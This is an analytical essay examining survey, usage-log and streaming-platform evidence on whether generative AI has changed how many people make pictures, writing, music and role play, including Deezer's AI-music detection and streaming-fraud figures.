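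The recovery doesn't fully explain these increases, though. Lockdown closed choirs and dance classes, but it gave some people more time to paint at home. The same article cites a DCMS survey from summer 2020, in which 14% of about 3,000 people said they were spending more time on home-based arts such as painting and drawing. The starting point for painting may have been unusually high, which would make a further rise of 40% more impressive. The rise in writing is also hard to attribute to venues reopening.

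AI could have contributed to both increases. But crafts such as pottery and woodwork also grew by a third with little help from generative AI, and a chatbot can't perform a dance routine for someone. Something other than AI could evidently produce increases this large.

The latest figures show a fall instead, and they are no easier to interpret. The department replaced the Participation Survey in October 2025, according to DCMS's *Community and Engagement Survey October to December 2025* (2026). In the first annual results, DCMS's *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026), overall engagement with the arts dropped from 91% to 84%. Engagement includes reading and going to the cinema, which are far more common than making anything. Reading fell from 63% to 56% in a year, and cinema-going from 54% to 51%.

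Overall engagement had never moved by more than two points a year in the old survey, so the new one probably accounts for much of the drop. The 2025/26 figures combine six months of each survey, but the new one dominates because it is much larger. It collected more than 175,000 responses, compared with about 33,000 in most years of the old one, according to DCMS's *Participation Survey*. A fall in painting or writing in these results would therefore be weak evidence that AI is displacing them. The earlier rises are also weak evidence that AI is spreading them. The starting point is uncertain too, because DCMS gave overall engagement in 2021/22 as 88% and then, a year later, as 85%.

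The new survey has a little direct evidence on whether lack of skill holds people back. DCMS asked people who had not engaged with the arts what had stopped them, then asked those who said they were not interested why. Half of that second group said they just weren't interested, and 26% said they had no artistic, creative or cultural skills. These people had little contact with the arts of any kind, so they may differ from people who go to galleries and wish they could draw. Lack of skill does put some people off, as enthusiasts believe, but lack of interest is the more common reason.

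### The United States

The United States has no comparable figure from after 2022. The main source is the Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, which the Census Bureau conducts with the National Endowment for the Arts and which reaches more than 37,000 adults. *By All Means, the Arts* (Pelz, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51.8% of adults had created or performed art in the 12 months before the 2022 survey. Their answers describe a period before most people had heard of image generators, so they provide a baseline for measuring any effect of AI. The survey has run every five years since 2012, so the next one is due in 2027.

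The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, a separate and shorter questionnaire, found that 16.3% of adults had made or performed art in the past month in 2024. This is far below the 51.8% mainly because that figure covers a year rather than a month. Someone who only sews a costume every October and sings carols every December would count in the yearly figure, but would count in the monthly one only if surveyed at the right time. The two figures could both be correct without any change in habits if each person who makes art in a year had a 31% chance of doing so in any given month. The surveys also differ in their methods and in how they ask about activities.

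Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at least twice, at different dates. Pelz and colleagues mention that the Census Bureau relaunched the pulse survey in 2025 as the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. If the new survey repeats the monthly arts question, it could show a change before the larger survey does, but it would have no baseline from before 2022 unless an earlier pulse survey asked the same question.

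Even within the larger survey, the direction of the trend depends on which activities are counted. Pelz and colleagues describe a slight decline in making and performing art between 2017 and 2022 across the full list of activities. But the questions about some activities had changed, so they also compared a smaller set whose questions had stayed the same. Participation in those activities rose from 31.9% to 42.8%.

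Kevin Kelly used an analogy with photography to argue that cheap tools spread creativity, and the longer American series offers a way to check it. Between 2002 and 2022, almost every American adult acquired a phone with a camera, as well as free places to publish pictures and prose. Yet the share who made photos, films or videos "as an artistic activity" rose only from 11.5% to 14.4%, and the share who did creative writing barely changed, from 7.0% to 6.9%. Americans obviously take far more photographs than they did in 2002, but most of them don't seem to regard their snapshots as art. So although sceptics could take these figures as a sign that cheaper tools rarely turn people into artists, the survey may have missed most of the effect of smartphones, and it could easily miss the effect of image generators too.

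### Why a trend would not show what AI did

None of these surveys isolates the effect of AI, and creative participation can change a great deal without it. In Australia, participation rose by 13 percentage points between 2016 and 2019, according to the Australia Council for the Arts, which compared only online respondents because the survey's method had changed. The comparable American figure rose by 11 points between 2017 and 2022. Both rises came before AI generators were in wide use and are larger than any effect one could reasonably expect from AI so far.

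An existing trend also makes the next result hard to interpret. If the US figure for the limited set of activities reaches 48% in 2027, it will be five points higher than in 2022, but below the roughly 54% expected if the earlier rise had continued. That could be read as an increase since generators arrived or as a slowdown in growth. Two earlier data points are too few to show whether the rise would have continued at the same rate.

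A flat trend may also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Sixty percent of Australians now name the cost of tickets or entry as a barrier to attending arts events, up from 55% in 2022. Daisy Fancourt, who studies the health effects of the arts at University College London, told South West Londoner that crafts are accessible partly because basic materials cost very little. High ticket prices might therefore lead some people to make things at home, while long working hours or new games cause others to make less, masking any gain from AI.

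The effect of AI might also be too small to detect. If a fifth of the 10% of Australians who had made visual art with AI had made no art before and now said they did, participation would rise by two points. That is only slightly more than chance could produce between two surveys of this size. The Australian figures are strong evidence against a large influx of people who newly see themselves as making art, unless a similar number stopped, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

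Generative AI can produce pictures, stories and songs, but it can't dance. If it were drawing many people into making art, the forms it can produce should have grown faster than dance, but in Australia they didn't. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of people doing contemporary dance stayed at 3%, while painting and drawing stayed at 11% and writing fell slightly. The comparison starts before the pandemic, so the reopening of dance studios should not distort it much. It is still limited evidence, because dance may have become more or less popular for unrelated reasons, and rounding hides small changes in an activity that only 3% of people do.

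A much better test would follow the same people for several years. Researchers could then compare what people made before and after first using a generator with what similar people made without ever using one. The surveys in all three countries use a new sample each time, so they can show changes in how many people make art but not who began or stopped.

### Whether people count a generated picture as their own art

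All of this assumes that people who generate pictures report them in arts surveys, and many Australians apparently don't. In 2025, 10% said they had used AI to create visual art or illustrations, but only 5% had reported making digital or video art before they reached the questions about AI. At least half of the people who made visual art with AI did not report any digital or video art. Some may have ticked painting, drawing or photography instead. Others probably ticked nothing because they didn't regard the picture as art.

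People leave out other digital work too. In the same survey, 12% had generated or edited videos on a digital platform. Creative Australia's *Digital Creativity* (2026) reports that in a different Australian survey from 2025, on "digital creative content", 19% had produced video, several times the 5% who reported digital or video art, and 20% had produced photography, more than twice the 8% who reported it as visual art. The second survey has covered this subject only once, so it can't show a trend, but the gaps suggest that many people who make things on a phone or computer don't think of them as art. They are even less likely to count generated pictures as art, since most Australians question the authenticity of AI-generated content.

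The English questions also leave respondents to decide whether making something with AI counts. One item in DCMS's *Community and Engagement Survey 2026/27 Paper Questionnaire* reads "Painting, drawing, printmaking, calligraphy, colouring". Colouring usually means filling in outlines that somebody else drew, so the department apparently doesn't require people to make the whole picture themselves. Someone who generated a picture by typing a description might reasonably wonder whether that counts too. They might also tick "other art or creative activities at home", which appears on the list published with the 2025/26 results. Someone who makes short clips with Sora has an easier choice, since that list includes making films or videos as a hobby, "including original animations". The list doesn't mention AI, so two people who did the same thing could give different answers.

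This uncertainty could make survey results misleading in either direction. If people leave out their generated pictures, participation may look flat when it has actually grown. If they come to see prompting as drawing, reported participation could rise in the next survey even though nobody has changed what they do.

Arts surveys could largely solve the problem by asking separately about pictures made with and without AI. They could ask, "In the last 12 months, did you make any pictures by drawing, painting or taking photographs? Did you make any by describing what you wanted to an AI tool?" They should then ask people who used only AI whether they had made pictures of any kind in the year before they first tried it. Those who had not are the newcomers enthusiasts have in mind, while the rest may have swapped one method for another.

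Surveys could keep their results comparable with earlier years by asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one. The difference between the halves would show how many people who make art are missed by the old wording.

Creative Australia could answer part of the question from its 2025 data. It asked nearly all of the same people about the art they made and their use of AI, so it could check how many of the 10% who made visual art with AI are among the 61% who said they had made none of the listed forms. If very few are, the tools mainly serve people who already make things, but if many are, several percent of Australians are making pictures that the official measure of creative participation largely overlooks.

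## What people ask the tools to do

Usage logs count requests for pictures whether or not users regard the results as art, whereas arts surveys depend on that judgment. OpenAI's logs show that people mostly use ChatGPT for advice, information and routine writing. Requests for fiction and role play made up less than 2% of messages in the year to June 2025, and requests for pictures and other media had reached about 7% by the end of that year. But people were by then sending 18 billion messages a week, so 1% came to 180 million.

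### How OpenAI sorted the messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these logs. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. No human read the messages. Software removed names and other identifying details, then a language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming. The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "10 more" is unclear by itself.

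The sample covers free and paid personal accounts, but not those that companies and universities provide. It also leaves out several groups of people:

- users who gave their age as under 18
- users who had not logged in
- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages
- users who had closed their accounts or been banned

The log also leaves out conversations that users had deleted. These gaps probably lead it to understate playful and private uses, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much. Teenagers may well make more joke pictures and fan fiction than their parents do, and people who write intimate role play have more reason than most to delete it.

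Since the researchers could not read the messages, they checked the model's labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them for research. People labelled a sample of these conversations, and Chatterji and colleagues report that their labels correlate highly with the model's. But people who agree to publish their chats may ask for different things from people who don't, so the model could be less accurate on private messages. Both sets of labels are also guesses at what the user wanted, so they could agree and still be wrong.

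### How much of the use is creative

Some categories clearly relate to everyday creativity, but none matches it exactly. OpenAI has published the classifier's instructions, which include sample requests for each category.

| Category | Sample requests | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Personal writing or communication | A birthday note for a girlfriend; a cover letter for a job | 8% |
| Multimedia (three categories combined) | A drawing of a rabbit in a tie; slides for a tax-law conference | Just over 7% by mid-2025 |
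| Creative ideation | Themes for a photography project; names for a coffee shop | 4% |
| Writing fiction | A sonnet about time; a rap about the ocean | 1.4% |
| Games and role play | A dungeon master describing a cavern; an "AI girlfriend" | 0.4% |

All the shares except the one for multimedia are averages over the whole year. The figures for personal writing and creative ideation are rounded and come from Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025), which lists the study's results by category.

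The three multimedia categories together made up about 7% of messages in mid-2025, so creating images, which is one of them, accounted for at most that share. The second category is analysing images, such as describing a photograph to a blind person or reading a chart. The third is making or finding any other media, which includes searching for a podcast about ancient history or making a spreadsheet of mortgage payments.

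Pictures, fiction, role play and creative ideas would together make up about 13% of messages if every multimedia message had been a request for a picture. The true figure is lower, because some multimedia messages had nothing to do with making pictures, and some requests for creative ideas, such as names for a coffee shop, are usually for work. But some everyday creativity is counted under other headings. A request for help with a speech for a colleague's retirement party counts as personal writing, along with job applications. A request for criticism of one's own short story counts as editing, along with essay proofreading, even though the writer has probably put more of herself into it than someone who asks for a sonnet about time, which counts as fiction.

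It is also hard to tell hobbies from obligations in a log. OpenAI used a classifier to label messages as related to work or not, and 73% of messages in June 2025 were labeled non-work. But the classifier's instructions mention only work and employment, so a poem that a student needs for a class would probably count as non-work, just like a poem for a friend.

Chatterji and colleagues also classified messages by intent, and 11% came under "Expressing", meaning that the user was neither asking for information nor asking the chatbot to do anything. This category is less relevant to creativity than it sounds. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes these messages as usually involving "personal reflection, exploration, and play", but telling the chatbot about a good day at the office would also count. A request for a poem would not, because it asks ChatGPT to perform a task. Expressing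 grew from just under 8% of messages in July 2024 to 13.8% a year later, which mainly shows that people were chatting more.

The study also matched messages to O*NET, a US government database of job tasks, and found that 9.1% involved "Thinking Creatively", more than six times the share for fiction. But in O*NET this category covers designing databases and developing safety procedures as well as creating artistic designs. The share was higher among work messages, at 13%, so much of this creative thinking probably had little to do with art.

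### Whether people mostly edit their own words

In about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, according to Chatterji and colleagues. This finding is often cited to counter the fear that AI is taking over creative work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists "AI is replacing human creativity" as a myth and describes ChatGPT as "more editor than author".

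The two-thirds figure combines three categories that the researchers describe as requests to modify what the user provided: editing or critiquing text, translation, and generating arguments or summaries. Including the third is doubtful, because the instructions they gave the classifier define it as creating arguments or summaries on topics that the user has *not* provided in detail. One of the examples is a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which ChatGPT would write itself.

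Moving this category to the other side leaves editing and translation, which together make up 54% of writing messages rather than two thirds. Writing made up about 28% of all messages over the year, with editing accounting for 10.6 percentage points and translation for 4.5. Translation is also a mixed case, since the sample requests include asking how to say "Happy Birthday" in Hindi. Editing and critiquing, the only category that clearly involves working on a draft, made up 38% of writing requests.

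Even these requests may not involve the user's own words, since someone can paste in a landlord's email or a web page and ask for a shorter version. Most of the text was probably practical, too, so the figure is weak evidence about whether people write their own poems and stories. Answering that would require knowing how often people bring a draft of a story and how often they ask for one from scratch, but the study doesn't separate stories from other drafts.

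### Small shares of a fast-growing total

Total messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, so a category's share could shrink even as its number of messages grew. The table shows how much each main topic would have grown if the total had grown exactly fivefold.

| Topic | Share, July 2024 | Share, July 2025 | Growth in number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 5 times |
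| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3.3 times |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 8.6 times |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 2.1 times |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 17.5 times |

Multimedia messages therefore grew at least seventeenfold in a year. That estimate uses a starting share of 2%, which could be rounded from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%. Growth would be 23 times with the lower share and 14 times with the higher one. In OpenAI's newer data, the share for July 2024 is 2.0%, which supports the seventeenfold estimate.

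Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion in June 2025. Multimedia's share of those totals grew from about 9 million messages a day to more than 180 million.

The number of people making pictures almost certainly grew less than seventeenfold. In the Reuters Institute's surveys of six countries, the share of people who made an AI image each week less than doubled over roughly the same period, from 5% to 9%. The two results are compatible because ChatGPT's users were sending more messages each, many of the new users lived outside those six countries, and some people probably switched from other image generators when ChatGPT's improved. The survey is a better guide to how many people take part, and the log is a better guide to how much they ask for.

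Even 1.4% of messages can represent a fairly common activity. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who each sent an average of 26 messages a week. At that rate, the average user would send about 19 requests for stories, poems or lyrics in a year. But a small number of enthusiasts may send hundreds while most people send none, and the published shares would be the same as if everyone sent 19.

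### The figures for 2026

OpenAI has continued the series as a public dataset called Signals. The latest version, released on 26 October 2026, covers a million messages a month, ten times as many as the first. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) draws on its 24 spreadsheets and reports that multimedia reached 8.8% of messages in September 2026. OpenAI put the share at 7.8% in the second quarter, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

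With a million messages, chance could move a figure like 8.8% by less than a tenth of a point. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, but this hardly affects a worldwide category of this size. Comparisons between versions of the data are less reliable. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. The 2025 study put writing at 36% of messages in July 2024, while the new files put it at 34.1% for the same month. That gap is about as large as the increase in multimedia from just over 7% in mid-2025 to 8.8%. The evidence for multimedia's long-term rise is much stronger, since the new files alone show its share more than quadrupling from 2.0%.

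The number of multimedia messages has probably continued to grow faster than their share of all messages. OpenAI reported 700 million users in July 2025 and more than a billion in August 2026. If each user sends as many messages as before, the total has grown by over 40%, and a rise in the multimedia share from about 7% to 8.8% would mean about 80% more multimedia messages.

The public files don't show how many of these messages asked for a picture. The classifier still uses detailed categories, but OpenAI publishes only the seven broad topics, so the public data can't be used to update the 2025 figures for fiction and role play or to separate making images from analysing them. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* reported in November 2025, from OpenAI's own statistics, that uploading an image was more popular than creating one. The two overlap, though, because people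 upload photographs to have them redrawn as well as to ask what they show.

OpenAI's image counts are more direct, but they include images made through its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. In September 2026, it reported 3 billion images a week. If we ignore the API images and assume a billion weekly users, the average is three images per user per week. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about a quarter of weekly AI users had made an image in the past week. If that also holds for ChatGPT, the people who made any images made about a dozen each on average. A dozen images could be twelve different birthday cards, which would suggest a new habit, or twelve attempts at the same card, which would suggest that the person cared how it turned out.

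### The Ghibli pictures and what followed

The share of multimedia messages rose unevenly. In March 2025, OpenAI built a much better image generator into ChatGPT, and users began turning family photographs, pet pictures and favourite memes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The craze spread across social media within days. Chatterji and colleagues found a large spike in multimedia messages in April. Their chart averages each day with the preceding weeks, so the actual peak must have been sharper than it looks. The share then fell but stayed well above its earlier level.

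Sceptics can fairly point out that the most popular use of a tool that could draw almost anything was to copy one studio's style. The pictures were more alike than the photographs they came from, and they required few decisions, since the user supplied a photograph and named a style. But a couple who had their wedding photo redrawn this way had a personal reason to do it, and sharing a joke that everyone else is making is an ordinary part of social life. On Kaufman and Beghetto's scale, most of these pictures were mini-c, the level for ideas that matter to the person who has them.

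After April, multimedia use stayed above its level before March, though it should have fallen back to about that level if people had only wanted to try something new. By September 2026 it was higher than in mid-2025. Some of the later growth followed the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, but that release can't explain all of it, because OpenAI reports that multimedia use had been rising steadily since the start of that year.

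This is good evidence that demand for pictures lasted, but it doesn't show that the same people kept making them. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users over this period. If each newcomer made a few pictures in the first month and then stopped, a steady supply of newcomers would keep the share high. OpenAI could find out by counting how many of the people who made their first picture in April 2025 made another in each of the next twelve months.

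We can also learn little about video from these figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only messages sent within ChatGPT, so it should leave out clips made in the company's separate Sora app. It does count a request to *find* a video explaining relativity as multimedia. We would need usage data from Sora itself to know whether its users came back after the first week. Download counts would not be enough, because people download many apps that they open only once.

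### Whether people got the picture they wanted

Chatterji and colleagues also measured how people reacted to results, by having a model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction or annoyance. Over the whole period, multimedia had the worst ratio of any topic, with 1.7 good reactions for every bad one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and more than seven for self-expression, which includes small talk and role play.

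Of the multimedia reactions that the classifier could label, 37% were bad. Most of this period came before the better image generator of March 2025, and all of it came before Images 2.0, so people are probably happier with their pictures now. OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions.

The complaints are also some evidence of how much people invest in what they make. Someone who asks for a smaller dog and a less orange sky is comparing the picture with an idea. A user who did not care would have taken the first version or closed the window, leaving the model no reaction to classify. So a low satisfaction score may partly reflect people who knew what they wanted. Counting how many times users revise an image before they stop would give much better evidence, and OpenAI should be able to do this from its logs.

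### Whether users branch out

Broadening can also mean that the same people take up more kinds of creative activity. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) seems to offer direct evidence of something similar. It followed a random sample of users who had opened accounts since October 2025. After six months, they had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, and they were sending 50% more messages than in their first four weeks.

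The first finding is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI counted how many of 53 task categories each person had ever tried and compared that with the number tried in the first four weeks. This count can rise but never fall. Suppose a man asks for recipes and travel advice in his first month, then later requests one limerick and one cartoon and never asks for either again. His total has doubled from two to four, but his habits haven't changed. The 53 categories also cover every use of ChatGPT, so most of the new tasks may have been non-creative, such as checking a contract or planning a diet.

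The increase in messages doesn't have this flaw, because it compares activity in one four-week period with activity in another. It suggests that people find more reasons to use ChatGPT as they get used to it. Similarly, the 2025 study found that the shift from work to other purposes happened mainly because existing users changed what they asked for, and much less because new users had different interests. This pattern would appear whether people who joined to write reports later asked for bedtime stories or for advice about back pain, so it doesn't show whether creative use grew.

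With a small change to its method, OpenAI could convincingly test whether people who came to ChatGPT for pictures also started using it for stories or songs. For each user, it could count the creative categories used at least three times in a month, then compare the first month with the sixth. The three-use minimum would exclude one-off requests.

### Role play

There are good reasons to think that games and role play are much more common than their 0.4% share of messages suggests.

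The way Chatterji and colleagues drew their sample is likely to understate role play, which is by nature a back-and-forth activity. They selected conversations at random and then took one message from each, so a long conversation was no more likely to be selected than a short one. If one conversation in a hundred is a role-playing session with 200 messages and the other 99 have four messages each, the session makes up a third of the messages, but this method would put it at about 1%. Real sessions on ChatGPT may be much shorter than that. The researchers weighted their results to match the number of messages sent each day, but they don't describe any adjustment for the length of conversations. The method is also likely to understate use by people who spend an evening revising one picture.

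The other reason is that people choose different services for different purposes. Programming, for example, made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Anthropic researchers found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Part of that gap exists because the Claude figure excludes personal conversations, but Chatterji and colleagues think part of it reflects different users. Similarly, someone who wants to spend hours talking to an invented character can use a chatbot designed for that, or an open model with fewer content restrictions. Those conversations don't appear in ChatGPT's logs, so the logs are poor evidence of how much role play people do with AI overall, even though they are good evidence of how people use the largest general chatbot.

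Evidence from public discussion has the opposite bias. Zao-Sanders collected and labelled posts from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that his sources were unrepresentative. They are probably right, since people are more likely to post about an emotional attachment to a chatbot than about routine requests such as shortening an email.

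Whether role play counts as creative expression depends on the request, as OpenAI's samples show. Giving the chatbot words so that it can reply with their opposites is a game, and hardly more creative than a crossword. Asking ChatGPT to be a girlfriend may be mainly a search for company. Exploring a cavern with ChatGPT as the dungeon master resembles tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, which most people would accept as a creative hobby, since players decide who their characters are and what they say and do.

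Ted Chiang's objection that a short prompt contains too few choices applies less to this kind of play. A player who types 20 words in each of 200 turns writes 4,000 words, about the length of a short story, and each turn responds to what has just happened. By that measure, she contributes far more than someone who requests a complete story in one sentence, though OpenAI's categories would count that request as fiction and her session as a game.

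How much the player contributes is a better test of whether making up a story with a chatbot is creative than whether the story is finished or read by others. Many sessions never reach an end, and usually nobody else reads them, but everyday creativity includes things people make only for themselves, and friends who improvise a story around a table don't have to finish it. The chatbot invents most of the world, and the player may only be choosing from the possibilities it offers, as readers do in a book with branching endings. If she types "continue" forty times, she is mostly a reader, but if she invents the characters and keeps steering the plot, she is at least a co-author. A company could estimate her contribution without anyone reading the sessions, by measuring what proportion of the words she wrote and how often she introduced a person or place that the chatbot had not mentioned.

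## Music, pictures and video: what is uploaded and what is watched or heard

AI slop has to be public, because its makers earn money only when a person or a bot plays, views or clicks on it. Platforms have therefore counted it far more thoroughly than anyone has counted chatbot stories, which usually stay private, or songs made for a friend. The best figures come from Deezer, a French music streaming service. On its busiest days, more than half of the new tracks it receives are fully AI-generated, but plays of AI tracks by real listeners probably make up less than 1% of all streams.

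### How bulk publishing earns money

Someone who wants to earn money from AI music can generate each song in seconds for a few cents at most. They then upload the songs through a distributor, a company that delivers music to many streaming services at once. Several distributors charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads, so each additional song costs almost nothing.

Low costs make it worthwhile to publish things that nearly always fail. Suppose a publisher spends 10 cents on each video, and one video in a thousand catches on and earns $200. A thousand videos then cost $100 and bring in $200. Unknown publishers can get such hits because recommendation systems typically show a new item to some users, then to more people if the first ones watch to the end or leave comments.

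Fraudsters can earn money from songs without any listeners by using bots to play them. Streaming services generally divide a fixed pool of royalties according to how often each song is played. If a service has $1 million to distribute and its users play songs 250 million times, each play is worth 0.4 cents. A fraudster whose bots add 5 million plays would collect nearly $20,000, all of it at the expense of other musicians.

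AI has made it harder to catch people who use bots to collect streaming royalties. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, explains that fraudsters used to play a small number of tracks over and over, and an unknown song with millions of plays soon attracted attention. They can now upload huge numbers of songs and play each one only a few thousand times. McEvoy's main example is Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician accused of taking more than $10 million in royalties with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. At half a cent per play, $10 million would require 2 billion plays. That is 100 million plays per song across 20 songs, enough to make each a major hit, but only 5,000 per song across 400,000.

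Streaming fraud works even if nobody likes the songs. The tracks only need to be long enough for a play to count, which is why Spotify's spam filter looks for tracks just over 30 seconds long, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. The filter also looks for mass uploads and for duplicates with altered titles or other details. McEvoy reports that Deezer makes each bot less profitable by paying royalties at a much lower rate after a user's first 1,000 streams, so a fraudster needs many more accounts.

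### What Deezer receives

Deezer's daily count of AI uploads has more than quadrupled since spring 2025. In the October press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) puts it at nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks. AI tracks first made up more than half of a day's uploads in June 2026, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

Deezer has several times published both the number of AI tracks uploaded and their share of all uploads, which together give the number of other tracks uploaded. The April 2025 figures come from the Associated Press article *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, and the January and April 2026 figures come from Deezer's announcements (2026).

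| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, and rounding in Deezer's figures could account for the small rise. So far, AI music has added to the music that people were already uploading. If the large number of AI tracks were discouraging amateur musicians from releasing their own recordings, the last column should have fallen. The number of human-made tracks could still have fallen modestly, because that column includes any AI tracks that Deezer failed to detect.

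### How Deezer recognises an AI track

Deezer's detector searches for traces of the software that produced the sound and does not use the style of the music. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, by three Deezer researchers (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), describes an early version. Many music generators have two main parts. One generates the piece in a compressed code, much as a language model generates a sentence. The other, a decoder, turns the code into sound and leaves faint, regular patterns that people seldom notice.

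The researchers needed tracks that differed from real music only in these patterns. If they had compared real classical recordings with AI-generated rap, their software might have learned to recognise rap instead of the patterns. So they took 25,000 real tracks, compressed each one and rebuilt it with nine versions of the decoding software. The original and its nine copies had the same tune, singer and file quality, but only the copies contained a decoder's traces. The researchers trained a fairly simple neural network to tell originals from copies using snippets less than a second long.

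The network was right 99.8% of the time on tracks that were not in its training data. It also recognised 99.9% of snippets from 50 pieces that MusicGen, a text-to-music generator, composed from scratch. But small changes to the audio could make detection fail. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, detection of copies made with some decoders fell from nearly 100% to between 1% and 3%. The network did equally badly on most types of decoder that it had not been trained on. Further training on the altered audio fixed the first problem, but the researchers expect people to keep finding new ways to evade detection.

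Nearly all of these errors were AI tracks classified as real. The network classified a track as real when it found no traces it recognised, and it still classified more than 99% of real recordings correctly after the researchers altered them. If the current detector behaves the same way, Deezer is more likely to undercount AI music than to overcount it. A false alarm rate of 0.3%, as in the original test, would wrongly flag fewer than 300 of the roughly 95,000 other tracks that arrive each day.

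Deezer's count of AI tracks seems to depend on how good its detector is. The company tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Wendel gives a total of more than 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day, well above the 60,000 to 90,000 a day that Deezer reported receiving. Deezer does not explain the difference, but an improved detector may have found older tracks that were previously missed.

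A more basic limitation for studying creativity is that the method detects who or what produced the sound, but not who had the idea or wrote the words. If a woman spends a week writing a poem for her mother and has Suno set it to music, the song would get the same "fully AI-generated" label as each of the 500 songs a fraudster generates in a morning.

### How much of it people hear

AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams on the platform.

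This figure is probably too low, because 85% was the rate for the worst month, not the whole year. Deezer said in January that the rate was *up to* 85% "depending on the month". In mid-2025, the Associated Press put it at up to 70%. The table shows how much the result depends on which rate is used.

| AI share of all streams | Genuine share if 85% are fraudulent | Genuine share if 70% are fraudulent |
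|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.45% | 0.9% |

The calculation assumes that Deezer catches all the fake plays and all the AI tracks. Missed fake plays would make the true share lower, and missed AI tracks would make it higher. By any of these figures, people rarely listen to music that Deezer identifies as AI-generated.

Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and leaves them out of its editors' playlists, so people mostly hear them by searching or following a link. Their small share of streams therefore doesn't show that listeners compared AI music with human music and rejected it. Comparing AI tracks' share of *new* uploads (half) with their share of *all* streams (1–3%) is also unfair, because most listening goes to songs that were already popular. A new recording by an unknown guitarist may do no better than a new AI track. Deezer could make a fairer comparison by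 reporting how many genuine plays AI tracks and other tracks by new artists get in their first three months.

Listeners on other services do seem to come across AI music. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In an eight-country survey by the polling firm Ipsos for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If the same share of the new subscribers thought so, at least 31% of them were wrong about their own playlists.

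The 57% figure can be true alongside a genuine listening share below 1%, because a very small proportion of AI tracks is enough to produce it. If 0.3% of the songs people save were AI-generated, and they were spread at random, a person with 280 saved songs would have a 57% chance of having saved at least one. The figure shows that AI music reaches many people, but not that they play much of it.

People also find AI music hard to recognise. In an earlier Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one real one could not tell which were which. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, about 12% would have passed by guessing at random, but only 3% did. Many people must have taken the AI songs for human ones, unless Ipsos counted "unsure" answers as failures. So if people avoid AI music, it is probably not because it sounds bad.

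Estimates of financial losses from AI music can be too high when they confuse uploads with listening. In McEvoy's article, Morgan Hayduk of Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection, says that AI's 18% share of uploads in early 2025 probably holds for other services too. He estimates the resulting loss at a billion dollars a year at least, and values each percentage point of the market at a couple of hundred million dollars. At that rate, a billion dollars is about five percentage points. On Deezer, though, AI tracks account for at most 3% of listening, and the service pays nothing for the fake plays it detects.

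Fraud of *all* kinds could cost that much. Fraudulent streams made up 8% of Deezer's total in 2025. Even if AI tracks accounted for 3% of streams all year and 85% of those were fraudulent, that would be only about a third of the fraudulent streams. The rest went to tracks that Deezer did not identify as AI, so most streaming fraud apparently still uses other music, although AI has made it easier.

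### Spotify's removals

Spotify's best-known figure is larger than any of Deezer's but harder to interpret. In September 2025, Music Business Worldwide reported that Spotify had deleted more than 75 million "spammy tracks" over the previous 12 months. Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks* describes them all as AI-generated, but Spotify's definition of spam includes things people did long before AI, such as uploading the same song many times under different titles.

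Bandwagon also reports that Spotify receives around 100,000 new songs a day, or about 37 million a year. That is half the 75 million tracks that Spotify deleted, so either the deletions include older tracks or the 100,000 excludes uploads that Spotify blocks on arrival. In both cases, the 75 million does not measure a year's output of AI music.

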